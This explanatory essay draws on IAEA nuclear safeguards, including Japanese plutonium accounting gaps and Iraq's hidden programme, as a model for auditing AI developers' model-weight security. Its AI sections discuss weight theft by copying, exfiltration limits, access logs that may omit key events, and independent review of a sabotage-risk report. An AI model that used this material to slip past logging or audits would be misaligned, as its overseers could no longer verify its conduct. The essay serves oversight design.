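# Nuclear safeguards declarations and inspector access as a model for AI security audits

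## What nuclear inspectors check and what AI weight-security auditors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each state counts its own uranium and plutonium, reports the figures to the IAEA, and admits inspectors to check them. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. During 2024, its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

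Companies that build advanced AI now make declarations too, describing how they guard their model weights and who can access them. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Governments, customers and independent assessors have to decide how far to trust these declarations. Nuclear inspectors have worked on that kind of problem for half a century, and some of their failures are well documented.

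### What a state declares

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges every member except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. These members sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which follow the template in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). Specialists call the template INFCIRC/153, its document number. The five nuclear-armed members voluntarily offer some facilities for safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, accept safeguards only on listed items.

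Under the template, the state runs a national accounting system, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings instead of compiling its own accounts from scratch. The state sends the IAEA several kinds of information, starting with design information. Before nuclear material enters a new plant, the state describes the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route that material takes through it, and the operator's accounting procedures. The IAEA uses this description to divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones whose inputs and outputs the operator can measure, and to choose where inspectors will take their own measurements.

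The state then files an initial report listing all the material the agreement covers, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, it files inventory change reports for each batch that arrives, leaves or changes form through nuclear reactions, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. The operator also periodically takes a physical inventory of the material actually present. A material balance report, due within 30 days of the inventory, compares the measured stock with the stock expected from the records. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. Some MUF is normal wherever a plant handles powders and liquids, because every measurement carries an error.

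These reports are based on the plant's more detailed accounting and operating records, which include tank calibrations, sampling results and the steps staff followed in each stocktake. The plant must keep these records for at least five years, and inspectors may read them. The state must also send the IAEA a special report without delay if it believes that more than an agreed amount of material may be missing, or if a barrier has changed in a way that would have let someone remove material.

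### What the inspectors do

Inspectors first compare the reports with the plant's records, then check the records against the material by counting items and measuring a selection of them. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* describes the main techniques as using instruments that measure an item's nuclear content without altering it, and laboratory analysis, which uses up a small sample but gives more exact data. Inspectors may watch the operator take samples and ask for duplicates. They may also check the calibration of the plant's instruments and bring their own.

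Inspectors use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again on each visit. Once an inspector has verified a container and sealed it, the old measurement still counts as long as the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". In June 2026 the Director General of the IAEA (2026) told its Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge for material at several Iranian facilities.

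INFCIRC/153 provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections, which differ in purpose and, more importantly, in where the inspectors may go.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Check the initial report and later changes; identify material entering or leaving the country | Places where the initial report, or inspections connected with it, point to nuclear material; notified shipping locations | At least a week; 24 hours for shipments |
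| Routine | Compare reports with records; verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of material; look into the causes of MUF | Agreed "strategic points", and the records | 24 hours for most plants and stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; a week elsewhere, reactors included; some visits without notice |
| Special | Follow up a special report, or information the IAEA finds inadequate | Further places or information, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

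Most inspection work is routine, and the template limits it tightly. For each reactor, the yearly maximum works out at 50 inspector-days. The state can object to an individual inspector and can have its own people accompany the visit. Inspectors may not operate plant equipment or give orders to staff. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, inspectors read it on the state's premises and leave it there. Governments wrote these limits to protect industrial secrets and keep plants running, and an AI company is likely to raise the same two concerns about an auditor.

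Inspectors can go beyond the agreed strategic points through a special inspection, but the agency must first consult the state and normally needs its agreement. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. If the Board considers an action essential and urgent, it can call on the state to take it immediately. It can also report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Under the IAEA template, the Board can report a state if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so withholding information from inspectors can be enough, even without proof that anyone has started building a weapon. The Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to supply reassurance.

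### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot track every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA uses a threshold called a significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope U-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20% U-235. That corresponds to 125 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment, or about 28 kg at 90%. Both thresholds differ from critical mass because they allow for material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

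Safeguards also set goals for timeliness, because finding out two years late that 8 kg of plutonium is missing is of little use. According to the Department of Energy, the standard goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month if the material is fresh, and within three months if it is in irradiated fuel, which is dangerous to handle and needs chemical separation. For low-enriched uranium the goal is one year. The IAEA has relaxed these intervals for states in which it has gained wider confidence.

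The goals roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb components, though less closely for the most weapon-ready materials. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and only seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal. A well-prepared state could therefore finish the components before a monthly check was due. These estimates assume that the workshops exist and have been tested, and they leave out transport and final assembly, so a finished bomb could take longer. Still, safeguards on these materials work largely by deterrence, because the state risks early detection and a response from the Board and the Security Council.

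### Correct is not the same as complete

A declaration here is a formal statement by the inspected party of what it holds and does, submitted for checking. It can be incorrect or incomplete. Suppose a traveller hands a customs officer a form listing two bottles of whisky in a blue suitcase. If the officer opens the suitcase and finds two bottles, the form is correct, meaning that what it declares is true. The form is complete only if it lists everything the traveller should have declared, including anything in the car. To check that, the officer needs either access to the car or some outside clue about what is in it.

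For most of their history, nuclear inspectors checked what states had declared. A paper the IAEA prepared for its 1989 General Conference described inspection goals mainly as timely confirmation that a facility's records were correct. The legal duty was always wider, since INFCIRC/153 covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, declared or not. But routine inspectors could go only to agreed points in declared plants and read the records there, which helped them catch false entries but gave them little chance of finding an undeclared building.

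Discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s led the Board to reaffirm in 1995 that safeguards should verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. States then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which widens what a state declares and adds short-notice visits known as complementary access.

Even with the protocol, the IAEA is slow to establish that a state's declarations are complete. Its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force. The IAEA bases the conclusion on finding no indication of undeclared material or activities after reviewing everything it knows, so it promises credible assurance and says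 that absolute assurance is not possible.

### Model weights, and the records of who reached them

An AI model in use consists of weights, the software that runs them, and safeguards around them. The safeguards can change while the model stays the same. In 2026, for example, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Someone who steals the weights can run them on other machines without the developer's safeguards.

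A company can fix safety gaps in a service it runs, but not in a copy of the model's weights on someone else's computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people working through Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could use models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. That was a serious gap, but Anthropic could repair it because those people were using a service it ran.

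The nuclear comparison first weakens over theft, because stealing weights means copying them. If 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store, a good enough stocktake will show that it is missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so counting the developer's files will never reveal the theft, and there is no material unaccounted for (MUF) to look for. Auditors have to rely on evidence of data movement and records of who accessed the data.

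Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published when the company moved to the third level of its own safety standards, describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The company called these limits preliminary. Under such limits, larger weights take longer to steal. In a hypothetical case, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes a second.

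Anthropic's main claim about who can reach its model weights is that access requires "two-party control". According to its May 2025 report, any employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, state a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also collects security events in central logs and runs automated analysis on them.

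This is a declaration in the nuclear sense, so an auditor can ask whether it is correct and complete. It is correct if every request really goes through a second person. The same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do, so the rule evidently had some gaps at the time. The declaration is complete if "any employee" covers everyone who could get at the weights. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its standard was meant to stop, and an argument on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, depended on who counts as an insider. One participant thought it a stretch to include the staff of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A list of Anthropic employees with access could be accurate and still omit people at the companies that host the machines.

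How well an outside reviewer can assess such claims depends heavily on the form of the evidence. A raw access log is the original machine-made record of each access to weights or to the keys that protect them. One line might give the time, the account, the machine, the file or key, and the approver. A developer-prepared summary is a report the developer compiles from its logs for the reviewer. It might state that 40 people reached the weights last quarter, each with a second approval. To get that count, the developer had to decide whether automated accounts count as people, whether an emergency override counts as an approval, and whether backup copies count as the weights. The summary doesn't show those decisions, so the reviewer needs the raw log to make them again and recount.

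The nuclear system has the same two layers, since a state's reports summarize its plants' records, and routine inspectors are entitled to check the reports against the records. Outside review of AI developers has so far relied on documents and answers to questions. Anthropic issued its *Sabotage Risk Report* in February 2026 with passages redacted, and committed to showing those passages to some external reviewers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a different Anthropic report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of the material it worked from: five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic wrote this material, though it is much more than the public gets.

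A raw log has its own weakness, because the developer's machines produce it. If a copy of the weights sits on a server that records nothing, every entry in the log can be accurate and the one access that mattered can still be missing. Nuclear inspectors address a similar problem by calibrating the plant's instruments, installing their own, and ultimately measuring the nuclear material itself. An auditor of weights can do something like the first two, but has no physical material to measure.

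When can an outsider rely on records that the inspected party keeps about itself? How much must the outsider see directly before that reliance is reasonable, and how much secret information would that expose?

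## Plutonium accounting in Japan

Japan is close to the most favourable case for relying on an operator's own records. The IAEA wrote its first safeguards procedures in 1959 for a Japanese research reactor (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that Japan has sometimes refused intrusive measures on commercial grounds, but that the agency has never accused it of doing so to divert material. Even so, two Japanese plants had gaps in their accounts equal to several bombs' worth of plutonium, and explaining the gaps took years.

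Both plants handled plutonium in bulk. A reprocessing plant chops up spent reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium. A fuel fabrication plant mixes plutonium powder with uranium powder to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel. Inspectors at a reactor can count fuel assemblies, but at these plants the operator has to measure liquids and powders, so some material unaccounted for (MUF) is normal.

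### The material balance

For each accounting period, usually a year, the operator works out

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

where receipts include plutonium separated during the period, and shipments include measured waste and losses to radioactive decay. Subtraction works because plutonium that has left is no longer there, which isn't true of a copied file.

CNIC, an anti-nuclear group in Tokyo, lists the 2007 figures for Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant, which was then running on trial. They cover the later stages of the process, from separation to storage. Rokkasho opened the year with 737 kg of plutonium, separated 1,880 kg, shipped none and closed with 2,612 kg, about 5 kg less than those figures add up to. Waste and decay explain roughly 4 kg of the difference, and the remaining 1.3 kg was material unaccounted for (MUF). In the same year, the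 older plant at Tokai appears, from CNIC's figures, to have had about 5 kg more plutonium on hand than its books predicted. Theft can't produce a surplus, so the excess must come from measurement or bookkeeping.

Random errors, such as the scatter between two samples from one tank, partly cancel over many batches. Systematic errors add up. If the operator has calibrated a tank wrongly, for example, every batch that passes through it carries the same error.

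### When should a gap raise an alarm?

Suppose a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an overall measurement uncertainty of 1%. The standard deviation of its material unaccounted for (MUF) is then 80 kg, which is roughly the size of gap that measurement error alone tends to produce. The IAEA needs a threshold above which it treats a gap as suspicious. In the 1970s, its outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

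For 5% false alarms the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. In one honest year out of twenty, error alone will push the gap past that. But a real loss of exactly 132 kg would trip the alarm only half the time, because error is as likely to shrink the apparent gap as to widen it. To trip it 95 times in 100, the loss has to be larger by another 1.645 standard deviations. So

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × plutonium handled between stocktakes

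which here comes to 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000 kg, or about 263 kg. That is 33 significant quantities. If someone took a single significant quantity, 8 kg, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nobody had taken anything.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990, when the plant was still being planned. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives Miller's result as 246 kg, assuming the same 1% uncertainty and one stocktake a year. That figure implies about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year instead of 8, which explains the difference.

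People inside the system didn't dispute the scale of the problem. Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7 or 0.8% would be too large to meet the detection goal. Her 2009 paper, *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, put the uncertainty at 80 kg on 8,000 kg, in a passage that Kuperman and colleagues quote. At 0.7%, the detectable loss is still 184 kg. Detecting a loss of 8 kg on a yearly balance would take an overall uncertainty of 0.03%. Inspectors' gauges in Rokkasho's most important tanks measure volume to 0.05%, and measuring the plutonium in each litre adds further uncertainty.

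For a time the IAEA used a looser target, based on what measurement could realistically detect, but it left this target out of the criteria it issued in 1991. Some people saw the removal as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it could equally be a way of concealing an embarrassing number. He also argued that after the attacks of September 2001 the agency should tolerate more false alarms, as airport passengers do. In 2014 he and his co-authors set out a practical objection, which is that operators who get too many alarms start to ignore them or switch the system off. Tolerating more false alarms wouldn't work at this scale anyway, because a threshold low enough to catch an 8 kg loss with 95% probability would also raise an alarm in about 94 of every 100 years when no plutonium was diverted.

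### The two gaps at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, on the coast north of Tokyo, started up in 1988. Staff soon noticed powder sticking inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where they handled it. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), the government-funded operator, PNC, had expected each box to retain about 1.5 kg. Three of the 17 boxes held 43 kg between them. By 1994 the plant's MUF was about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities.

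PNC knew where the powder was. It had worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States to design an instrument that measured the deposits without opening the boxes, and Japanese officials said that IAEA inspectors had checked the deposits that April. But the instrument's uncertainty was about 15%, and 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg. Lyman explains that even if the whole discrepancy was powder left in the boxes, the IAEA could not exclude with 95% confidence that at least one significant quantity was missing. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open, remove the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC balked.

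The dispute stayed private until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, disclosed the gap and asked the US State Department to seek the plant's closure. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) put the gap at 70 kg, enough for nine bombs. Officials then admitted that they had known about it since 1988. They had left it out of their records of the plant's total plutonium until the institute asked about it, though one insisted, "We never intended to hide the discrepancy." PNC shut the plant, recovered the powder and replaced old glove boxes at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, which could still exceed a significant quantity.

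The plutonium was probably in the boxes, as officials said, but critics were right that nobody had measured it well enough to be sure and that PNC had resisted the one step that could settle the matter.

The second gap was at the Tokai reprocessing plant, in operation since 1977. On 28 January 2003 the Japanese government announced a shortfall of 206 kg. Strictly speaking, this was a shipper/receiver difference, not MUF. Power stations had used reactor-physics software to estimate the plutonium in their spent fuel, and the reprocessing plant had measured it after dissolving the fuel. The 206 kg was the accumulated difference between those figures up to September 2002, about 3% of the plutonium the plant had processed.

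On 1 April 2003 the government cut the figure to 59 kg. The breakdown is in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry:

| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Into liquid-waste tanks with the washings from a filter, bypassing the tank where the plant measured its input | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay between the power station and the measurement at Tokai | 29 kg |
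| Stuck to the chopped metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). That explanation is incomplete, because more than half of the original gap was real plutonium that had passed through an unmeasured route. Inspectors had known about the problem for some time. In 1996 Japan agreed to let the IAEA take random samples from the waste tanks. The results, which reached the Japanese authorities in 1998, differed from the operator's declarations, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The operator then improved how it prepared and analysed its own samples. MEXT conceded that the correction had taken too long.

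The remaining 59 kg is about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, close to what a 1% measurement error would produce, and the ministry considered it reasonable on those grounds. It is also more than seven significant quantities. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste and on old fuel tubes. The IAEA endorsed the revision and remained confident that no one had diverted any material. Accounting that leaves a remainder of that size can't rule out diversion by itself, so the IAEA also had to rely on seals, cameras, inspections and checks of the plant's design.

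### Checking the operator's figures by sample

All these calculations rely on the operator's own measurements. An operator that invents its closing stock can report any MUF it likes, so inspectors have to verify the reported figures as well as the arithmetic.

Inspectors check the operator's list by picking items from it at random, measuring them independently and comparing their results with the operator's. At Rokkasho's uranium store, for example, the inspector selects the bottles and sets up a scale and a radiation detector. The operator brings each bottle over, and the inspector watches it go back into storage.

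How many items are enough? Call the number on the list N, the number of false ones D, and the acceptable risk of missing every false one β. If inspectors check n items, each false item escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all D escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/D))

In a store of 1,000 cans, each supposed to hold 1 kg of plutonium, someone who wants a significant quantity (8 kg) has to empty eight cans, so D is 8. If β is 0.1, its eighth root is about 0.75, so inspectors need to check about 250 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty. If the 8 kg could come out of a single item, D would be 1 and inspectors would have to check 900.

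A careful thief would spread the loss across many cans. Taking 100 g from each of 80 cans makes D equal to 80. A sample of 28 then has a 90% chance of including a falsified can, which the inspector can catch if the instrument can detect a 10% shortage. If the thief takes 10 g from each of 800 cans, almost any can the inspector picks will be short, but only by 1%, which may be within the measurement error. Inspectors therefore use quick checks on many items and precise ones on a few. They also average the differences between declared and measured amounts across the whole sample, because small shortages repeated across many cans can show up in the average even when no single can looks wrong.

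Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, advise that the operator and the state should not normally receive the inspectors' data until the operator has made its declaration. Otherwise the operator could adjust its figures to match.

### What Rokkasho added

Rokkasho's planned capacity is 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times that of the Tokai plant. The IAEA began work on the plant's safeguards in 1987. It needed sources of assurance beyond measurement because, according to Ehinger and Johnson, the available measurements could never be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity at a plant of that size.

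Part of the answer was near-real-time accounting, which means drawing up the balance about weekly from instrument readings while the plant runs, instead of once a year after a clean-out. The percentage error stays the same, but it applies to much less plutonium. At 8 tonnes a year, about 154 kg passes through in a week, and 3.29 × 1% of that is 5 kg, which is below a significant quantity. Miller had shown that weekly balances could detect a sudden loss of 8 kg.

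A full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week. Operators have to estimate what is inside running equipment, and the estimates can be poor. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total uncertainty of 6% for the system that measures plutonium in Rokkasho's powder-handling boxes. Slow theft is also harder to detect than sudden theft. A theft of 150 g a week would fall well within each week's measurement error, and combining the weekly results also adds up the calibration errors they share.

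Accounting described as near-real-time can still take months to reveal a loss, as an accident in Britain showed. In 2001 the operator of the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield and its European inspectors described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak, and solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium escaped. The company's safeguards staff noticed the anomaly in March 2005, before any safety detector had given a clear warning, but by then the leak had been running for eight months without anyone trying to hide it.

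At Rokkasho the IAEA also wanted readings that didn't depend on the operator. Inspectors have their own pressure gauges on the 12 most important tanks and tap the operator's signal from 80 less important vessels. Software checks whether the volume leaving one tank matches the volume arriving in the next. Anyone falsifying the data would have to make all the readings agree, which is much harder than altering one. Inspectors had used the same idea at a small German plant, copying readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson judged that faking several charts consistently would have taken the operator great effort, although the IAEA had no independent proof that the charts were genuine.

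Sharing equipment was meant to save money, but securing shared instruments against tampering was expensive, and Ehinger and Johnson recommended that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own wherever possible. The inspectors' on-site laboratory is also shared, and Kuperman and colleagues object that this creates an opportunity for tampering. The arrangement gives inspectors quick results and spares them from shipping every sample to Austria, but it depends on strict control of the samples, instruments and software.

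None of this equipment helps with a route the inspectors don't know about, as the 106 kg in Tokai's waste tanks had shown. At Rokkasho, inspectors traced critical pipes and rechecked a random selection of cells just before workers sealed them permanently. They also recorded the layout with a laser scanner so they could look for later changes. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) wrote in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that the biggest challenge of the design checks was making sure nobody altered anything afterwards. Some areas are now too contaminated to rescan.

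Inspectors use seals and cameras, known as containment and surveillance, for much of the remaining monitoring. Rokkasho has about 70 camera systems. Before a canister of plutonium product goes into storage, instruments weigh it, measure its contents and read its number. Neutron detectors and cameras then track it along the corridor to a store with two separate layers of surveillance.

The measurement before storage is essential because a camera can show that a canister stayed where it was but not what was in it. Seals and cameras are also of little use among the pipes, valves and pumps where most of the processing happens, and inspectors need a lot of time to review the footage. Johnson also wanted short-notice random inspections, and in 2014 Kuperman and colleagues complained that such measures were still not in place. Even with all this equipment, Ehinger and Johnson thought the most valuable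 resource was a well-trained inspector walking around the plant.

### A gap without deceit, and a balance without honesty

No evidence of diversion emerged from either gap at Tokai, although PNC was slow to acknowledge the first. At a plant with a standard deviation of 80 kg, an honest operator would report a surplus or shortfall of more than 8 kg in about 92 years out of 100. A gap of that size is a reason to investigate further, but it is poor evidence of theft.

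A very small MUF is also weak evidence that no plutonium was diverted. Honest plants will sometimes produce one because their measurements are good or their errors happen to cancel. But an operator could also understate the plutonium in its dissolved fuel and remove the surplus, and the MUF could still be zero because the surplus was never recorded. Or it could overstate the plutonium in its waste and remove the difference. To detect an understated input, inspectors need an independent sample from the input tank or the power station's estimate for comparison. To detect overstated waste, they need a sample of the waste, which inspectors at Tokai did not obtain until 1996, after the plant had been running for 19 years.

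## Iraq's undeclared programme before 1991

In Iraq, unlike Japan, the accounts of declared material gave inspectors little cause for concern. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it came into force, and IAEA inspectors came twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, outside Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what they checked there: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. In November 1991, a British minister told Parliament that the agency's pre-war reports had shown no significant diversion of declared material, but that Iraq had got round safeguards anyway (Hansard, 1991).

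### The programme beside the declared one

*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) traces the secret effort mainly to June 1981, when Israel bombed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha. Iraq's leaders then turned to enriching uranium. Over the next decade they tried at least five methods and spent more than $1 billion.

Iraq's most advanced enrichment effort was electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which the United States had used to make uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. EMIS sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter U-235 a little more sharply, so it lands in a separate collector. The method is slow and expensive, but the Americans had published much of the technology and export controls did not cover the main equipment. In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build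 an EMIS plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. The plant was meant to produce 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Iraq also began a duplicate plant further north, and a separate group worked on centrifuges at Rashdiya with help from German experts.

Iraq did much of the development work at Tuwaitha itself. In a laboratory there, it separated about 5 g of plutonium. Roughly half of this came from fuel that Iraq had made in secret and irradiated in one of the two reactors the inspectors visited. The quantity was tiny, but Iraq had misused a declared reactor without the inspectors noticing.

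By the summer of 1990 neither enrichment method was close to producing enough uranium for a bomb. After invading Kuwait that August, Iraq decided to take the highly enriched fuel that the IAEA had under safeguards. Albright puts it at 39.5 kg of uranium in 175 fuel elements, which works out at about 33 kg of U-235 before use, more than one significant quantity. Engineers planned to process one element a day, so the job would have taken almost six months. With two inspections a year, Iraq could have started just after one visit and dissolved most of the fuel before the next.

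In January 1991, Allied bombing stopped Iraq's plan to divert its declared nuclear fuel. Workers had by then cut the ends off a single fuel element. The IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, so Iraq's declaration of it had remained correct for five months after the government decided to divert the fuel.

### Why routine inspection missed it

At Tuwaitha, routine inspectors had access only to strategic points in declared areas, which covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraqi staff escorted them to two or three facilities, according to Demetrius Perricos, who led the first post-war inspection and was interviewed for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, which Iraq had built against air attack, hid what lay behind them. Iraq could also refuse particular inspectors, so the agency could not freely choose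 whom to send.

The IAEA considered secret plants when it designed these procedures. As Carlson and colleagues explain, it assumed that a state building a bomb would probably move material between declared and undeclared plants, and that inspectors would notice if material was missing from a declared plant or present when it shouldn't be. The agency recognised that a state might keep the two sets of plants entirely separate, but believed its inspectors could not detect that. It also thought governments would never accept international police roaming their territory, and it expected countries with intelligence services to pass on what they found.

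Iraq mostly kept the two systems separate. According to Thorne, it had nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA, some from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some from its own phosphate ores. A significant quantity of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, so Iraq had nearly 40 significant quantities. None of this uranium could show up as material unaccounted for (MUF), because it had never been included in the opening stock or the receipts.

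Random sampling has the same limit. An inspector who samples from the operator's list will never pick a building that isn't on it, even if they check every listed item with perfect instruments. An accurate declaration also isn't good evidence that the state is honest about everything else. A government with a secret plant has a strong reason to keep its declared accounts accurate, since a discrepancy would bring inspectors back.

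### What inspectors found after the war

UN Security Council Resolution 687, adopted on 3 April 1991, set terms for the ceasefire and gave Iraq 15 days to declare its weapons-usable nuclear material and related facilities. The IAEA was to inspect them and destroy or remove whatever the resolution prohibited. A new UN Special Commission could send inspectors to sites that Iraq had not declared.

A 35-member team arrived in mid-May. With Iraqi help, it quickly found most of the reactor fuel, but the suspect buildings contained no equipment. Some showed signs of further wrecking after the bombing, and someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to cover traces of earlier work. Iraq described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but it had an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for that purpose. The team noticed this and took photographs.

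Back in Vienna, a veteran of the Manhattan Project sorted the photographs into two piles. Perricos recalls him saying that one set of buildings was for enriching uranium to 5% and the other for enriching it further, as at the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Reconnaissance photographs also showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. The discs were magnets for the EMIS machines.

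The second team went to a military camp where the discs were supposed to be. Guards kept the team out for three days, and by then the equipment had gone. A few days later inspectors arrived unannounced at another camp. While officials argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of IAEA reports, adds that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

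In September, inspectors acting on intelligence found papers from the weapons project in two buildings in central Baghdad. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back for about six hours and, as they later admitted, removed the files on weapon design. They then held the inspectors in a car park for several days. But the inspectors had kept a progress report describing work on a bomb's trigger and explosives.

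*Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) also credits swipe samples, in which inspectors wipe a surface and analyse the particles they pick up. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, thought unannounced visits and information from other governments had been important too. The reliance on intelligence later contributed to allegations that inspectors in Iraq were serving foreign spy agencies.

### Declarations that followed the evidence

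Iraq kept revising its declarations for seven years, often just after someone had shown the previous version to be false.

| Date | What Iraq declared | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April 1991 | No weapons-usable material or related facilities | The deadline in Resolution 687 |
| 27 April 1991 | Material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium processing plant | An IAEA letter explaining what it had to list |
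| July 1991 | Three enrichment methods, plutonium separation and the unreported uranium, with two further lists that month | The convoy photographs and the threat of tougher sanctions |
| October 1991 | Research on nuclear weapons | The Baghdad documents |
| 1992 | A 60-page account of the programme, then a version of about 100 pages | Iraq's own initiative, then experts' comments |
| Summer 1994 | Research on enrichment by laser | Information from other governments |
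| August 1995 | The plan to divert reactor fuel, and the true roles of two major sites | Hussein Kamel's defection |
| March to September 1996 | Two drafts and a final text of the new "full, final and complete" declaration | An IAEA request |
| 1997 | Additions and corrections to the final text | IAEA comments and technical visits |
| March 1998 | One consolidated text | Further technical discussions |

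Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had supervised the weapons programmes. When he left for Jordan, Iraq tried to pre-empt whatever he might reveal by handing over centrifuge materials and more than 500,000 pages of documents, which it said it had found at a farm belonging to his family. Baute maintains that inspectors had already uncovered the broad extent of the programme. Even so, in more than four years of being free to go almost anywhere, they had not learned of the 1990 plan to divert safeguarded fuel.

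Iraq blamed the IAEA for the repeated revisions. In *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate complained that officials had to write from memory because the IAEA had taken their records. It counted 71 IAEA comments on the final text, which ran to more than 1,600 pages, and suspected the agency of raising minor points to avoid clearing Iraq. According to an IAEA report published by the United Nations (1997), Iraqi officials answered the agency's questions as narrowly as they could and corrected only the errors and omissions it had specifically identified. Inspectors therefore learned little from each new version about what they had not yet found.

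By 1998 the IAEA had found no significant discrepancy between Iraq's final account of the programme and the agency's own understanding of it. The agency had carried out more than 500 inspections in Iraq and removed or destroyed all the weapons-usable material and enrichment equipment it knew of. It still warned that finding "no indication" of prohibited items did not establish that none existed, and advised governments to assume that Iraq had kept documents and sample components.

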